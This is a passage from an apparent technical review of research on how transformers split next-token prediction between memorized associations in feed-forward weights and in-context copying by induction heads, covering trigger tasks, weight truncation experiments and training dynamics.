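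*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) later compared training methods on a related recall task in which some characters are much more common than others. Networks trained with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, were more accurate than those trained with SGD or AdamW at every width tested. How slowly networks learn rare triggers may therefore depend partly on the optimizer.

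### Generic and specific successors after the same trigger

In the trigger task, the correct output is certain once the network has seen it. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) instead makes the two kinds of knowledge compete directly. It uses a single trigger, followed with probability α by a generic token that is the same in all sequences, and otherwise by a target specific to the sequence. Similarly, in English the word "to" often precedes "the", but in a story about Mary it may precede her name.

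With α = 0.5, a two-layer transformer first learned to predict the generic token and only later the target. After training, it gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. Removing the second MLP raised the target's probability to about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to places where the target had followed the trigger and avoided those where the generic token had. A network trained without generic tokens attended to everything that followed a trigger and became selective only after further training with generic tokens.

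Chen and colleagues explain the order by analysing the first training step in a one-layer model. The feed-forward layer receives the last token directly. Because this token is always the trigger, the layer can associate the trigger with the generic token from a few examples. The attention layer starts by averaging evenly over the whole sequence, which dilutes this association. With equal learning rates and C possible tokens, the attention layer contributes about 1/C as much as the feed-forward layer to predicting the generic token, and its contribution needs on the order of C examples to stand out from sampling noise. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token, the attention layer gains more from attending to places where the target followed the trigger.

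This analysis covers only the start of training. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, prove that the same division holds after training in a one-layer model with linear attention. One layer is enough because each input vector already contains the previous token. They fix most of the weights' structure in advance, so their proof does not establish that ordinary training always finds this solution.

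The construction also shows that the feed-forward layer depends partly on the attention layer. The attention layer's score for the target grows with the number of times the target has followed the trigger. To keep the generic token's probability at α, the feed-forward layer has to match that score and add ln(α/(1 − α)). It can do this only if it receives the output of attention as well as the last token. Five of the six models that did not reach the lowest possible loss in this task had a feed-forward layer that received only the last token.

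Low training loss did not guarantee general copying either. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained 13 versions of the model with only four possible targets, then tested them on tokens that had never been targets in training. Models with fully trainable weights failed even when they had reached the lowest possible training loss. The only models that passed had the structure of all their weight matrices fixed in advance. This failure may depend on the small number of targets, since a network can probably learn to promote four particular tokens without learning to copy arbitrary ones.

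Attention can store the generic token without a feed-forward layer. When Chen and colleagues trained a network without MLPs, a weight matrix in attention stored the token in the single direction with the smallest nonzero singular value, meaning the weakest direction along which the matrix still acts. Removing that direction filtered out the generic token and left the correct targets. Chen and colleagues prove this for a reduced model with two targets and α between 0.2 and 0.4.

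### Truncating feed-forward weights in language models

Chen and colleagues then tested whether pretrained language models divide the work similarly. They applied an existing technique called LASER to MLP weights in Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout training. LASER replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its largest singular values.

In 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the correct name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" after 14,000 training steps. Truncation raised the ratio to 12.3. The model learned to predict "the" within about ten steps but could not reliably choose the correct name until after 2,000. The small networks learned in a similar order, although the full sentence task requires more than copying a successor.

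Another example is less relevant to this competition. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain", and truncation changed these to 0.027 and 0.300. "Spain" does not occur in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights too, and truncation weakened a generic stored association relative to a more specific one. "The" is also a reasonable continuation, and Chen and colleagues note that a more precise prompt gives "Spain" without truncation.

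The researchers also tested truncation on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after truncation.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
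| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt them with four or eight. If it only removed an obstacle to using the context, it should not reduce accuracy with more examples. It probably also removes useful knowledge, and the additional examples may already suppress the generic answers.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives more direct evidence of where language models store global transitions. In trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, it found small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. These weights were concentrated in the first MLP and were critical to performance even when they made up less than 0.2 percent of the total. In Chen and colleagues' two-layer network, the generic association was instead in the last MLP, so its location there may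 not carry over to a deep network.

### How much the stored table slows in-context learning

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly stored associations hold back an induction head. Their two-layer network, which has attention but no MLPs, has to predict a token's successor from pairs in the context. Common tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorize, but rare tokens have none because they never recur across sequences.

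The network first learns the transitions common to all sequences, which requires strengthening only one direct association between the current token and the output. The induction head needs three changes that work together, one in each of the two attention layers and one in the output weights. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four quantities, learning closely followed the same course as in unrestricted training.

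Let f be the fraction of predictions that involve rare tokens, and let v be the probability that a common token has an unusual successor. Once the network has fully learned the usual partners, and if the vocabulary is large, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

$$f+(1-f)\,v$$

of its original size. This is the share of the data that the memorized associations cannot predict. If f and v are both 10 percent, the induction head gets 19 percent of its original gradient, and if both are 1 percent, it gets 2 percent (own arithmetic). The calculation concerns plain gradient descent. AdamW partly compensates for small gradients, so the delay could be shorter with it.

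A global table can't predict transitions that change between sequences, however long the model trains, so these transitions continue to provide a gradient for the induction head. Retrieving a chain from a memorized pool can suppress in-context estimation more completely, because retrieval can eventually predict the training data better than counting does.

By contrast, Musat and colleagues conclude that repetition within a sequence makes the induction head form sooner. They prove that if the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the head's gradient is about b times as large, because each occurrence adds the same signal and the irrelevant pairs cancel on average.

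The evidence from language-model training is less clear about timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* trained a two-layer, 50-million-parameter model while varying the share of text passages that contain repeated token pairs, with batch size and context size held fixed. Induction heads did not form at the lowest share, 30 percent. More repetition made them develop faster once they had begun to form. They also tended to begin forming earlier with more repetition, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).
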